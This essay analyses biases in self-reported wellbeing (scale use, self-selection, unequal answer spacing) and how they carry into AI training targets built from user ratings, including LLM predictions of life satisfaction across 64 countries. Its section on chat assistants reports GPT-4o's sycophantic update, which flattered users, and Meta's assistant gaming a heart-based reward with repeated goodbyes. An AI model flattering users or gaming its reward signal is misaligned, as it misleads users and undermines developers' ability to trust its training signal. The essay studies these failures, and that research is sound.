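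The participants were themselves an opt-in sample of American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They received $4.50 for a survey that typically took 36 minutes. Of the 5,970 people who finished, the researchers kept the 3,358 who passed their quality checks. Of these, 46% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 22% of US adults, and 7% were 65 or older, compared with 21%. The "average participant" who defines the common scale is therefore a fairly young, educated person with a lot of practice at online surveys.

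The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, a page of commissioned reviews from 2025, is positive about the theory but more cautious about the evidence. One reviewer, Caspar Kaiser, wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The other, Alberto Prati, pointed out that large surveys have room for at most two or three calibration questions, and that it is unclear how well the method works with so few. A revised version of the paper will add data from a large representative US sample. The Unjournal also lists as an open question whether calibration works in low- and middle-income countries, which matters a great deal for a welfare target meant to represent everyone.

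### Anchoring vignettes

To compare countries, researchers have mainly used an older method called anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves and then, on the same scale, rate one or more imaginary people from short descriptions. If respondents in one country rate the same imaginary person higher than respondents elsewhere do, researchers conclude that they use the scale more generously and adjust that country's self-ratings downwards.

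This conclusion depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the person in the vignette. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands the described life in the same way, apart from random error.

Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2011), in *Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?*, applied the method to satisfaction with household income in the United States and the Netherlands. Their vignettes described married people with two children whose after-tax income was half, equal to, twice or four times the national median. In the raw data, Americans were decidedly less satisfied with their own incomes than the Dutch, but after correction the two distributions were essentially identical. The correction also strengthened the link between income and satisfaction within the United States.

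The median American income bought more than the median Dutch one, so the American vignettes described families who were better off in absolute terms. If respondents took this into account, Americans judged incomes more harshly than the method assumes, and the correction was too small. In that case, Americans might be more satisfied with their incomes than the Dutch.

*Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) uses data on 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with slightly over 60% of the Italians.

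Respondents also rated two imaginary people. John is a 63-year-old widower with heart problems who has just enough money to get by and sees his children and grandchildren regularly. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with arthritis who owns her house, has many friends and often goes on holiday. More than 20% of Danes thought John would be satisfied or very satisfied, compared with fewer than 10% of Italians and French people. For Carry, the figure was nearly 80% among Danes and below 40% among the French.

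Angelini and colleagues fitted a model in which the thresholds between the five possible answers vary with a respondent's country, age, education, health and other characteristics. When they applied the same thresholds to everyone, Denmark's gaps with Italy and France disappeared. The Netherlands replaced Denmark as the most satisfied country, and the Czech Republic replaced Italy as the least satisfied.

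The corrected ranking agrees better with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Angelini and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the correction is right, because people collect satisfaction data partly to capture what such objective measures may miss.

The economist Angus Deaton has questioned whether vignette ratings are comparable, since people may be unable to imagine a life unlike their own. The correction may also remove real differences in wellbeing. Suppose a vignette describes John, a widower with heart problems, and such a man would get better care in Denmark than in Italy. Danes may assume that John gets this care and rate him higher. The method would then treat a real advantage of living in Denmark as generous scale use and subtract it from the Danes' scores. Telling people not to think of their own lives may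 not help. Benjamin and colleagues asked people in one survey to assume that everything the vignette left out was as in their own lives, and in another to rate situations in other people's lives. The ratings were related to people's own wellbeing almost equally in both surveys.

Still, the gap of about 40 percentage points between Danish and French ratings of Carry seems too large to come from imagined details alone. Differences in scale use probably explain some of Denmark's lead, but the evidence that they explain all of it depends on two short stories about people in their sixties and seventies.

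### Agreeing, extreme and middle answers

Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied people's habits of answering, which they call response styles. Some people tend to agree with statements or give high ratings whatever the question (high a). Others prefer the ends of the scale (high b) or the middle (low b).

These habits seem to vary by country. In *Life Satisfaction* (2009), which also used vignettes, Kapteyn and colleagues found that Americans were more likely to choose the ends of the scale and the Dutch more likely to stay in the middle. Satisfaction also varied more with income in the United States. Without a correction, it would be hard to tell whether money matters more to Americans or they exaggerate all differences. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez in which countries' average wellbeing scores were related to their schools' pass marks.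 People who grew up thinking of 5 out of 10 as a pass may well use a 5 differently from those who thought of it as a fail.

Researchers have tried to remove response styles without asking extra questions. One simple method rescales each person's answers so that everyone has the same average and spread. But someone who rates health, family and work highly may really be doing well in all three, and rescaling would erase that information. Another method words half the items negatively, so that a tendency to agree cancels out. The Satisfaction With Life Scale doesn't do this, since all five of its statements are positive. The method also assumes that a person's shift is the same for positive and negative items. Benjamin and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, and differences in stretch would remain even if it held.

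### People who use only 0, 5 and 10

Some people don't use the whole scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, argues that people who find numbers difficult simplify an 11-point scale to its bottom, middle and top values. In a large Canadian survey, less educated people were more likely to choose these focal values. People with lower incomes were also more likely to choose them, but to a lesser extent.

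Some people use only a few of the answers on the scale, such as 5 and 10. Shifting or stretching the scale cannot describe this habit, which can even rank people in the wrong order. Someone who would answer 8 on the full scale will probably choose 10 if they consider only 5 and 10, which places them above someone who used the full scale and answered 9. This may be why an earlier study found that people who answered 10 were older, poorer and less educated than people who answered 9.

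Focal answers can also reverse differences between groups. For example, everyone in a less educated group might be at 8 and everyone in a more educated group at 8.5. If half of the less educated group simplify the scale and answer 10, the group's average becomes 9, and education appears to make people less satisfied. Economists have repeatedly found that education does little for life satisfaction, or even lowers it, once they account for income. Barrington-Leigh fitted a model with two kinds of respondents, one using the full scale and one using three points, and estimated what everyone would have answered on the full scale. The negative effect of education disappeared, as did the high life satisfaction of a disadvantaged population, and the estimated effect of income rose modestly.

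Nobody can see which respondents simplified the scale, so the model estimates this from the pattern of answers and people's characteristics. If some less educated people are entirely satisfied and say so, the model may count part of their satisfaction as rounding. A German panel offers some reassurance, because its respondents moved away from the ends of the scale over the years, as one would expect if they were getting used to it.

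Focal answers might also explain some of the strange results from the Global Flourishing Study, such as the Tanzanians on step 5 of the ladder who were about equally likely to rate their satisfaction 0, 5 or 10. Barrington-Leigh's data come from Canada, Britain, Australia and the United States, where far more people have had a long education than in Tanzania. If focal answers are more common where people have less schooling, they will distort comparisons between countries more than comparisons within Canada.

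### Whether the steps are equally far apart

Even if everyone used the scale the same way, the step from 3 to 4 might represent a larger change in wellbeing than the step from 8 to 9. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this threatens nearly every finding from happiness surveys. The answers show only the order of wellbeing levels, which is usually not enough to determine which of two groups has the higher average wellbeing.

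An invented example with three possible answers shows the problem.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 35% | 35% |

If the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, group B is slightly happier, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. If "pretty happy" is much closer to "very happy" and is scored 2.5, group A is happier, with 2.40 against 2.23. Both scorings keep the answers in order, and nothing in the table shows which is right. The ranking would stay the same under every such scoring only if one group had a larger share of people above every dividing line between answers. Group A has a larger share above the first line (90% against 70%), but group B has a larger share above the second (35% against 10%).

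Bond and Lang also noted that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The people who answer "very happy" in one group could be far happier than those who do so in the other, which could reverse the groups' ranking even when the steps between answers are equal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, accept that such reversals are possible and ask how unequal the gaps between neighbouring answers would have to be to produce them. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. In the example, counting "pretty happy" as 2.5 makes one gap three times as large as the other and gives a value of 0.5. But group A overtakes group B at only about 0.11, because their averages were close to begin with.

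Kaiser and Lepinteur then used several kinds of experiment to find out how people space the answers. Many people spaced them equally or almost equally, and extreme departures were rare. An earlier pilot by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, suggested the same, though it had only 128 participants. In Adu's conversion of the PANAS, by contrast, an equal rise in the total meant about twice as much at the bottom of the scale as slightly higher up. Adding up ten items may create unevenness that a single question does not have.

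Kaiser and Lepinteur used a range of plausible spacings to re-run published analyses covering more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. Most of the papers were about wellbeing, and the others used similar scales for things such as trust and attitudes to risk. About 25% of the wellbeing results changed sign under some plausible spacing, and about 60% did when any spacing was allowed, as Bond and Lang's argument permits. Precise estimates were far more robust than imprecise ones. Of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing, while those that had only just reached significance were very fragile.

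This answers much of Bond and Lang's objection, though a quarter of published results is still a lot. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the estimates hardly changed when people answered on a continuous scale instead of one with separate steps, so differences between people who give the same answer seem to matter little. But their recodings apply the same spacing to everyone and keep the answers in order, so they do not cover Danes who rate more generously than Italians, or people who say 10 when they mean 8.

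### Why relative sizes matter

The relative sizes of associations were much less stable than their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at unemployment and income, which many of the papers had studied. Job loss almost always went with lower wellbeing and extra income with higher wellbeing, but the income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially under plausible spacings of the answer options.

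Suppose job loss lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points and doubling someone's income raises it by 0.3. Two doublings, or four times the income, would then make up for losing a job. If job loss mostly moves people between low answers and income mostly moves them between high ones, stretching the bottom of the scale and squeezing the top might change these figures to 0.7 and 0.2. It would then take three and a half doublings, or about 11 times the income, to make up for losing a job. The income required nearly triples, even though neither effect changes sign.

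Governments use ratios like these to put a money value on things that have no market price, as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) note in an earlier version of their paper. A system with a learned welfare target would need them too. Knowing that unemployment is bad and income is good might be enough to avoid harming people. But choosing between helping 100 people move from 3 to 4 and helping 120 people move from 8 to 9 requires knowing how the two steps compare in size. If they are equal, the second option is better, but if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as large as the step from 8 to 9, the first option is better.

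Comparing better lives with longer ones also requires a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither better nor worse than not existing. For example, the Happier Lives Institute compares raising 100 people from 6 to 8 for one year, which adds 200 points, with giving 100 people at 6 an extra year of life. The extra years are worth 600 points in total if the neutral point is 0, but 100 if it is 5. In the institute's pilot, participants on average put the point where they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, and the point where they would be indifferent between living and dying at 1.3.

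## How wellbeing reports become a training target, and how the errors travel with them

Even a developer who could correct for differences in how people use rating scales would not have a report from every person about every outcome. The usual solution is to ask some people, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions to guide what a system does. Several companies already do this, mostly with questions about their own products. Developers would probably build a welfare target from life satisfaction reports in the same way, so these companies' methods show where errors could enter it.

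### Video platforms

YouTube once relied heavily on clicks to decide which videos to recommend. In 2012 it added watch time, because people often click on a video and then find that it isn't what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. People can also stay up late watching videos and regret it, so YouTube asks viewers to rate some videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't fill in most surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone would have answered, and it checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. YouTube's current *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the things it uses.

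This check can't detect self-selection, because the answers YouTube holds back also come from people who chose to respond. If people who ignore surveys are less satisfied than otherwise similar people who respond, the predictions could match every held-back answer and still be too high for the people who didn't respond.

Google researchers found signs of this problem in a large, unnamed recommender system (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*). The system showed surveys uniformly to all users, but users answered only about 2% of them, and response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher. The researchers trained one network to predict both a user's satisfaction and whether that user would respond, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users and situations that rarely produce one. Because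 very large weights make training unstable, they capped the weights, which they acknowledge leaves some bias. The cap affects answers from the people least likely to respond, because those answers needed the largest weights. In a live test, the new model still reduced dissatisfying experiences, especially among users who seldom answered surveys.

Google has also used predicted satisfaction in reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across more than two million interactions, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to satisfaction, which is a good reason to ask people. But only about one interaction in several thousand came with a rating, so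 the satisfaction part of the reward was a prediction for all the others.

Answers are even rarer at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a system that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of these questions get a click, so Kuaishou has an answer for less than one view in 10,000. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge. As a result, Kuaishou never asks the people who swipe away at once, many of whom presumably disliked what they saw.

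Facebook's survey for its short videos, Reels, asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company picks viewing sessions at random and weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who responded. A model then predicts each user's interest from the main recommender's predictions of what that user will do, such as watch to the end or press "like". For people who have never answered the survey, this in effect relies on these behaviours meaning the same thing as they did among people who answered. Meta lists bias in survey sampling and users with little history on the platform among its unsolved problems.

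### Chat assistants

Makers of chat assistants can learn from ratings that users volunteer by pressing a button. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

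The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. One measure in such user trials is the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the model learned from, and that measure is unlikely to reveal what is wrong with the feedback. OpenAI also admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

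This episode is better evidence about what people reward in the moment than about self-selection. OpenAI does not say what share of users press the feedback buttons or how they differ from other users, who may have enjoyed the flattery just as much. It plans, as one remedy, an extra round of testing for users who want to give feedback. These testers would also be volunteers, and probably keener than the people who press the buttons.

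*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at Meta in more detail. Users of the company's assistant can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in this training data and labelled all the others as negative. Someone who never uses reactions therefore looks the same as someone who disliked every answer. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. An assistant trained on hearts will bring the tone of these conversations into all the others.

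### Wearables

Models trained on wearable data fill in much larger gaps. SensorFM, a Google model described in Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues' *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), first learned to reconstruct hidden stretches of sensor records from five million people, which requires no questionnaires or diagnoses. The researchers then used data from 13,985 participants in three separate studies to link the patterns it had learned to 35 outcomes, eight of them about mental health. Clinicians judged an AI health assistant's summaries to be more personal and safer when it was also given predictions of these outcomes than when it had only the wearable data.

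The five million records help the model recognise patterns, but it learns what those patterns imply about mental health only from the 13,985 people who answered questionnaires. If days with little walking go with low mood in that group, the model may infer low mood from such days in anyone, including a contented pensioner who likes to stay at home. Adding another five million people without questionnaires would not correct this.

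Academic researchers have fewer participants. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) released data from an iPhone app for studying heart health, along with 32 outcomes for models to predict, including life satisfaction. The release covers the 11,894 of 16,993 participants who agreed to share their data widely. The median participant was 39 years old, 77% were male and 82% were white. About half supplied less than a week of data. Around 1,145 lived in the UK and 80 in Hong Kong, and most of the others lived in the United States. Apple's software also doesn't record whether someone was inactive or had put the device down, so the researchers had to devise rules for guessing, which could mistake a day without a watch for a day of inactivity.

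Schuetz and colleagues present these outcomes as a way to compare models and warn against using the predictions for diagnosis or screening. A developer who used such a model to estimate life satisfaction in Hong Kong would be relying on patterns learned from American iPhone owners, with data from at most 80 local people to correct them.

### Satisfaction with a product and satisfaction with life

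The video platforms and chat assistants learn from reactions to individual videos or messages. No deployed system is publicly known to optimise life satisfaction directly, although companies do not publish everything their systems optimise. Research seems to have the same gap. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that improving users' welfare is a motive for aligning language models, but that researchers have not explicitly made welfare a core principle of alignment design.

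Someone can give five stars to each of twenty videos and still wish they had gone to bed. A video rating leaves out what the viewer would have done instead, while life satisfaction at least partly reflects it. YouTube has tried to narrow this gap by asking people who give high ratings whether the video was, for example, inspirational or meaningful. YouTube's Beaupré, quoted in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, says the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". That is closer to wellbeing than a click, but it covers only time spent on YouTube.

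The companies also judge their surveys partly by commercial results. Meta reports that its interest model raised total engagement by 5.2% and improved user retention. These results could be a loss for any users who would be better off watching less. YouTube also considers more than satisfaction. It doesn't want to recommend flat-Earth videos, even to people who say they are very satisfied with them.

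Product ratings are therefore poor evidence about how people's lives are going. But self-selection and differences in scale use affect them in the same way as reports of wellbeing, and companies have far more experience training systems on product ratings.

### Two policies and two groups

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. A system must choose between policies U and V for a population split equally between groups A and B. Policy U raises latent wellbeing by 0.5 points in A and 1.0 in B. Policy V raises it by 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The average gain is 0.75 under U and 0.60 under V, so U is better.

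Now suppose that A's reports move one point for each point of wellbeing (b = 1), but B's move only half a point (b = 0.5). Under U, reports rise by 0.5 in both groups. Under V, they rise by 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Suppose also that B supplies only 10% of the data. A target that learns the average change in reports will score the policies as follows:

U: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50

V: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

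The system picks V. The table shows what happens if the developer corrects one error or both.

| Target | Score of U | Score of V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average gain | 0.75 | 0.60 | U |
| Raw reports | 0.50 | 0.74 | V |
| Groups reweighted to equal halves | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Scale use corrected | 0.55 | 0.76 | V |
| Both corrected | 0.75 | 0.60 | U |

Both corrections are needed. Reweighting alone gives B its proper share of the data, but its members' gains still look half as large as they are. Correcting scale use alone doubles B's apparent gains but still gives them only 10% of the weight.

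The errors multiply because each one changes how much a group's wellbeing counts. Rosenfeld and Xu write social welfare as an average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses in order to give some people priority. A biased dataset also assigns weights, but nobody chooses them. For each group, the weight is

(share of the data / share of the population) × loading

This gives 1.8 for A (0.9/0.5 × 1) and 0.1 for B (0.1/0.5 × 0.5). A point of wellbeing in A therefore counts 18 times as much as a point in B. Self-selection contributes a factor of nine and scale use a factor of two.

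Real datasets can be more lopsided than this one. B supplies a fifth of its proportionate share of the data, while retired people in the Mappiness data had about one forty-fourth of theirs. A loading of 0.5 is more extreme for an entire group, though some individuals have one that low. If B's loading were 0.8, reweighting alone would put U back ahead, 0.65 to 0.56, whereas correcting only scale use would still leave V ahead. In this example, self-selection is therefore the more damaging error unless scale use differs a great deal.

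The calculation assumes that the developer averages whatever is in the dataset. Some platforms instead predict an answer for every user. If the model takes each person's group into account and learns B's reactions correctly, averaging its predictions over the entire population gives each group its proper half of the weight, and U and V both score 0.50, as they do after reweighting. But a model with little data from B may rely on patterns learned from A. If its predictions for B lie halfway between the two groups' reported gains, it will predict that V raises B's reports by 0.5 instead of 0.2. V then scores 0.65 and again beats U, which scores 0.50.

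Better prediction would fix that mistake, but it would not correct for scale use. Developers reward the model for predicting what people report, and people in B report 0.5 after a gain of 1.0. A perfectly accurate model would therefore pass YouTube's test on held-back answers and still count B's gains at half their size. If the members of B who supply no data would gain more from U than those who do, making both corrections would still understate how much better U is.

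### Which error matters for which use

The example measured both policies by the change in people's reports, so differences in intercepts cancelled, as they do whenever people are compared with themselves. Intercepts matter when a developer compares levels between groups. Suppose average wellbeing is 5 in group C and 6 in group D, but C's intercept is 2 points higher. C reports an average of 7 and D reports 6, so a programme for the worse-off group would go to D by mistake. If C's wellbeing rose to 6, its reports would rise to 8, and the estimated gain of one point would still be correct.

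Unequal loadings can also hide who is worst off, because people with low wellbeing look better off than they are if their answers stay near the middle of the scale.

| Use | Different intercepts | Different loadings | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank options for one person from that person's own reports | Cancel | Do not change the order | No effect |
| Add up gains across people | Cancel | Mislead | Misleads if participants gain more or less than others |
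| Weigh one person's gain against money or engagement | Cancel | Mislead | No effect if the estimate uses only that person's reports |
| Decide which group is worse off | Mislead | Mislead | Misleads if participants are happier or less happy than others |

Wellbeing reports are safest when used to rank options for a single person, because someone who reports every gain at half its size will still report the larger of two gains as larger. A music app that learned which songs improve a listener's mood from that listener's reports would not need to know how other people use the scale.

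This safety disappears once the system adds the reports to another signal. Google's reinforcement-learning system combined predicted satisfaction with engagement signals. Suppose a user would be one point more satisfied with video X than with video Y, but Y scores 0.7 points higher on engagement. If the user's loading is 1, the system recommends X. If it is 0.5, X's reported advantage in satisfaction shrinks to half a point, and the system recommends Y. People who express themselves with restraint would then get recommendations that depend less on their stated satisfaction and more on their clicks, even though they care about satisfaction just as much.

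Cut-offs cause a similar problem for intercepts. Suppose two people's enjoyment of YouTube's videos rises by the same amount. A generous rater goes from three stars to four, and a strict one goes from two to three. Only the first change adds to valued watch time. YouTube does adjust some signals for the individual. For example, it gives little weight to shares from people who also share videos they rate at one or two stars. But this adjustment uses the star ratings to judge other signals, and YouTube describes no similar adjustment for strict raters. Meta also reduces its five-point answers to two categories before training.

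Even without a cut-off, differences in people's intercepts can cause errors if a model pools data from many people. A video watched mostly by generous raters will collect high ratings, and a model that doesn't account for who gave them will recommend it to strict raters too. The errors no longer cancel because the system is ranking options for one person using other people's reports.

A person's own intercept may also change over time. People may redefine what a 7 means after moving to another country, switching the language of an app or following its advice about how to be happy. If an app coaches its users to rate their moods more generously, comparing each user's ratings with their earlier ones will show a gain even if their moods haven't improved.

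### Optimising hard on a biased target

Choosing V instead of U lowers average wellbeing by 0.15 points. A system with more options can make a worse mistake. Suppose it also considers policy W, which raises wellbeing by 1.0 in A and lowers it by 2.0 in B. Average wellbeing falls by 0.5 points, so doing nothing would be better. But B's reports fall by only 1.0, so W scores 0.80 on the raw target (0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.0), higher than either U or V. Any change scores above zero on this target if B loses less than 18 points for each point A gains. The more thoroughly a system searches, the more likely it is to find such changes. Reweighting the groups would be enough to reject W, which would then score zero.

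Random errors are less dangerous. Suppose each option's score is its true gain plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the better-scoring of two options, its choice will have an average score of about 0.8 and an average true gain of 0.4. If it picks the best-scoring of 100, those averages rise to about 3.5 and 1.8. The wider search overstates the gain by more, 1.8 instead of 0.4, because options whose errors inflate their scores are more likely to be picked, but it still produces a larger true gain. With W, a wider search made the result worse, because the error consistently favoured the same people.

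Han and colleagues show what happens when developers optimise for a target that had looked reliable. They first used their reward model to score ten versions of Meta's assistant, none of them trained to get more hearts from users. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts users gave. They then trained three more versions, weighting predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

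Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts than to the version trained without them, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, because messages with that word had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

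Hearts were linked to good conversations until versions were trained to get more of them. Training broke that link because saying goodbye is an easier way to get hearts than improving the conversation. Even the most successful version received hearts on only about 0.13% of its messages. Its tone also became more cheerful in the other 99.87%, and the hearts reveal almost nothing about what users thought of the change in those messages.

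Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small error in a learned reward can lead to the worst possible outcome. In their example, a system reaches a valuable goal through a step that is slightly unpleasant in itself. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the step before it is worth −1, and getting back to that step takes about 100 moves. A system that keeps pursuing the goal averages almost 1 per move. But if the learned reward values the preparatory step at 5 instead of −1, because people who chose it were looking forward to the goal, the system can stay at that step forever. It then receives 5 per move under the learned reward but −1 per move under the true reward, which is the lowest possible.

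The proof covers only this simple example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result for later work. The same kind of error could still affect reports of wellbeing. People may rate their lives highly because they expect a promotion or a wedding, and a system that learned from these ratings might assign more value to the expectation than to the event. The example also shows why the average size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences, since a mistake about one situation can do great harm if the system can stay in that situation indefinitely.

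Gentle optimisation seems to do much less damage. Meta gives videos only a "modest boost" for high predicted interest. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. These results come from the same kind of survey that the model learned from, so they can't show whether people who never answer also benefited. Still, a system that gives some weight to an imperfect measure of satisfaction may well be better than one that follows only clicks and watch time. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the lower weight produced a third of the extra hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness that the higher weight did, and the researchers saw none of the repetitive goodbyes.

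Optimisation can also change the data later used to train the target. If the system adopts V, people in A gain twice as much as people in B, and some people in B may lose interest and stop using it. Suppose B's share of the data falls from 10% to 5%. V's score rises from 0.74 to 0.77 while U's stays at 0.50, and the system will now accept a loss of up to 38 points in B for each point that A gains, instead of 18. A system like Kuaishou's, which keeps learning from new answers, could repeat this cycle many times without anyone deciding to give B less weight. Nobody seems to have measured such a cycle in reports of wellbeing. But the cycle requires only that less satisfied people respond less often, as Google's researchers found in their surveys.

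## How models trained on human data misjudge wellbeing by country

When a model has little data from a country, it must rely on patterns learned elsewhere. Language models are an extreme case, because a developer can ask one how satisfied people in Ethiopia are without collecting any reports there. The model bases its answer on what people have written about money, health, marriage and the country itself. Researchers have checked such predictions, and those of models that infer mood from phone sensors, against what people in many countries report.

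### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on World Values Survey data from 1,000 respondents in each of 64 countries. They turned each respondent's answers into a profile that included country, age, education, income, health, sense of freedom and religion, then asked each model to predict how satisfied that person was with life. They also fitted ordinary regressions to 80% of the respondents and used them to predict the life satisfaction of the other 20%.

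The regressions' predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B and 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate model. The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on about 51,000 of the survey's own answers. But an error of 1.80 is still large, since guessing 7 for everyone would give about the same error if the answers followed a bell curve.

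An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives the average and spread of the predictions.

| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 |

Gemma's average was one point too low, which probably explains much of its error. The other three models came close to the right average, but all four models' answers varied far too little. The models made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, the people it is most important for a welfare target to identify.

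Some loss of spread is unavoidable. If half the people with a certain profile would answer 5 and the other half 9, a sensible guess for each of them is 7. But these errors cancel out in a country's average, so they cannot explain why the models also made countries look alike.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues estimated how much people's satisfaction in each country differed from that of Americans with similar incomes, health, education and other characteristics. In the survey, these differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. In the models' predictions, most were within half a point of zero, and Llama's were within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians reported higher satisfaction than comparable Americans, but the models predicted that theirs would be about the same or lower. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest scores in the survey, but the models placed them only modestly below average.

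Errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. The researchers attribute this to the models learning mostly from text about rich, well-connected countries. This is plausible, but satisfaction also tends to vary more among people in poorer countries, which would lead to larger errors with any prediction method. Better evidence for their explanation is that satisfaction in the survey rose more steeply with income in less developed countries, while all four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

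### Whether the survey answers are a fair standard

These comparisons treat answers to a single survey question as the truth, even though answers to such questions are hard to compare across countries. Colombians score far higher on this question than on Gallup's ladder, while Americans score about the same on both. On the ladder, Colombia's advantage over the United States would probably disappear, and the models' predictions for Colombia might look less mistaken. The steeper income slope in poorer countries could also come from a higher loading there, meaning that answers change more for the same change in wellbeing.

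A more basic problem with the Iraqi data is that many respondents gave nearly the same number for their life satisfaction as for their household's place in the income distribution. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports this pattern in the same wave of the survey. Interviewers or respondents may have confused the two scales. Whatever the cause, Iraq's low score is poor evidence that the models misjudged Iraqis.

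In the 64-country study, the prompt also gave the models a slightly different scale, from 0 to 10 instead of the survey's 1 to 10. A person 70% of the way up would answer 7.3 on the survey's scale and 7 on the models' scale. This difference could account for a few tenths of a point of error in the overall level, but not for the narrow range of country effects.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues reply that differences between countries persist across repeated surveys, so they must be genuine rather than noise. Persistence rules out random error, but a national habit of giving high or low answers would also persist.

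None of this makes the models' flatter estimates more accurate than the survey. The researchers asked the models to predict people's answers, including the effects of how people use the scale, and the models often failed. There is also no reason to think the flattening removes only differences in scale use. It brought the estimates for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe much closer to those for the United States, and differences in scale use seem unlikely to explain all of the gaps in the survey. A developer can conclude that these models are bad at predicting survey answers in some countries, but can't tell from this how far they misjudge people's wellbeing.

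### Learning from similar wording

The models usually got the direction of a factor's influence on wellbeing right but often misjudged its size. They gave education and the importance people attach to democracy more weight than these have in the survey, and income and perceived freedom less. They also exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how often people write about these factors in connection with a good life.

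To study how the models generalise, the researchers invented influences on satisfaction that could not have been in the models' training data. They gave each model fabricated research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then added one line to survey respondents' profiles, describing either one of these two conditions or one of five others worded to fall between them, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

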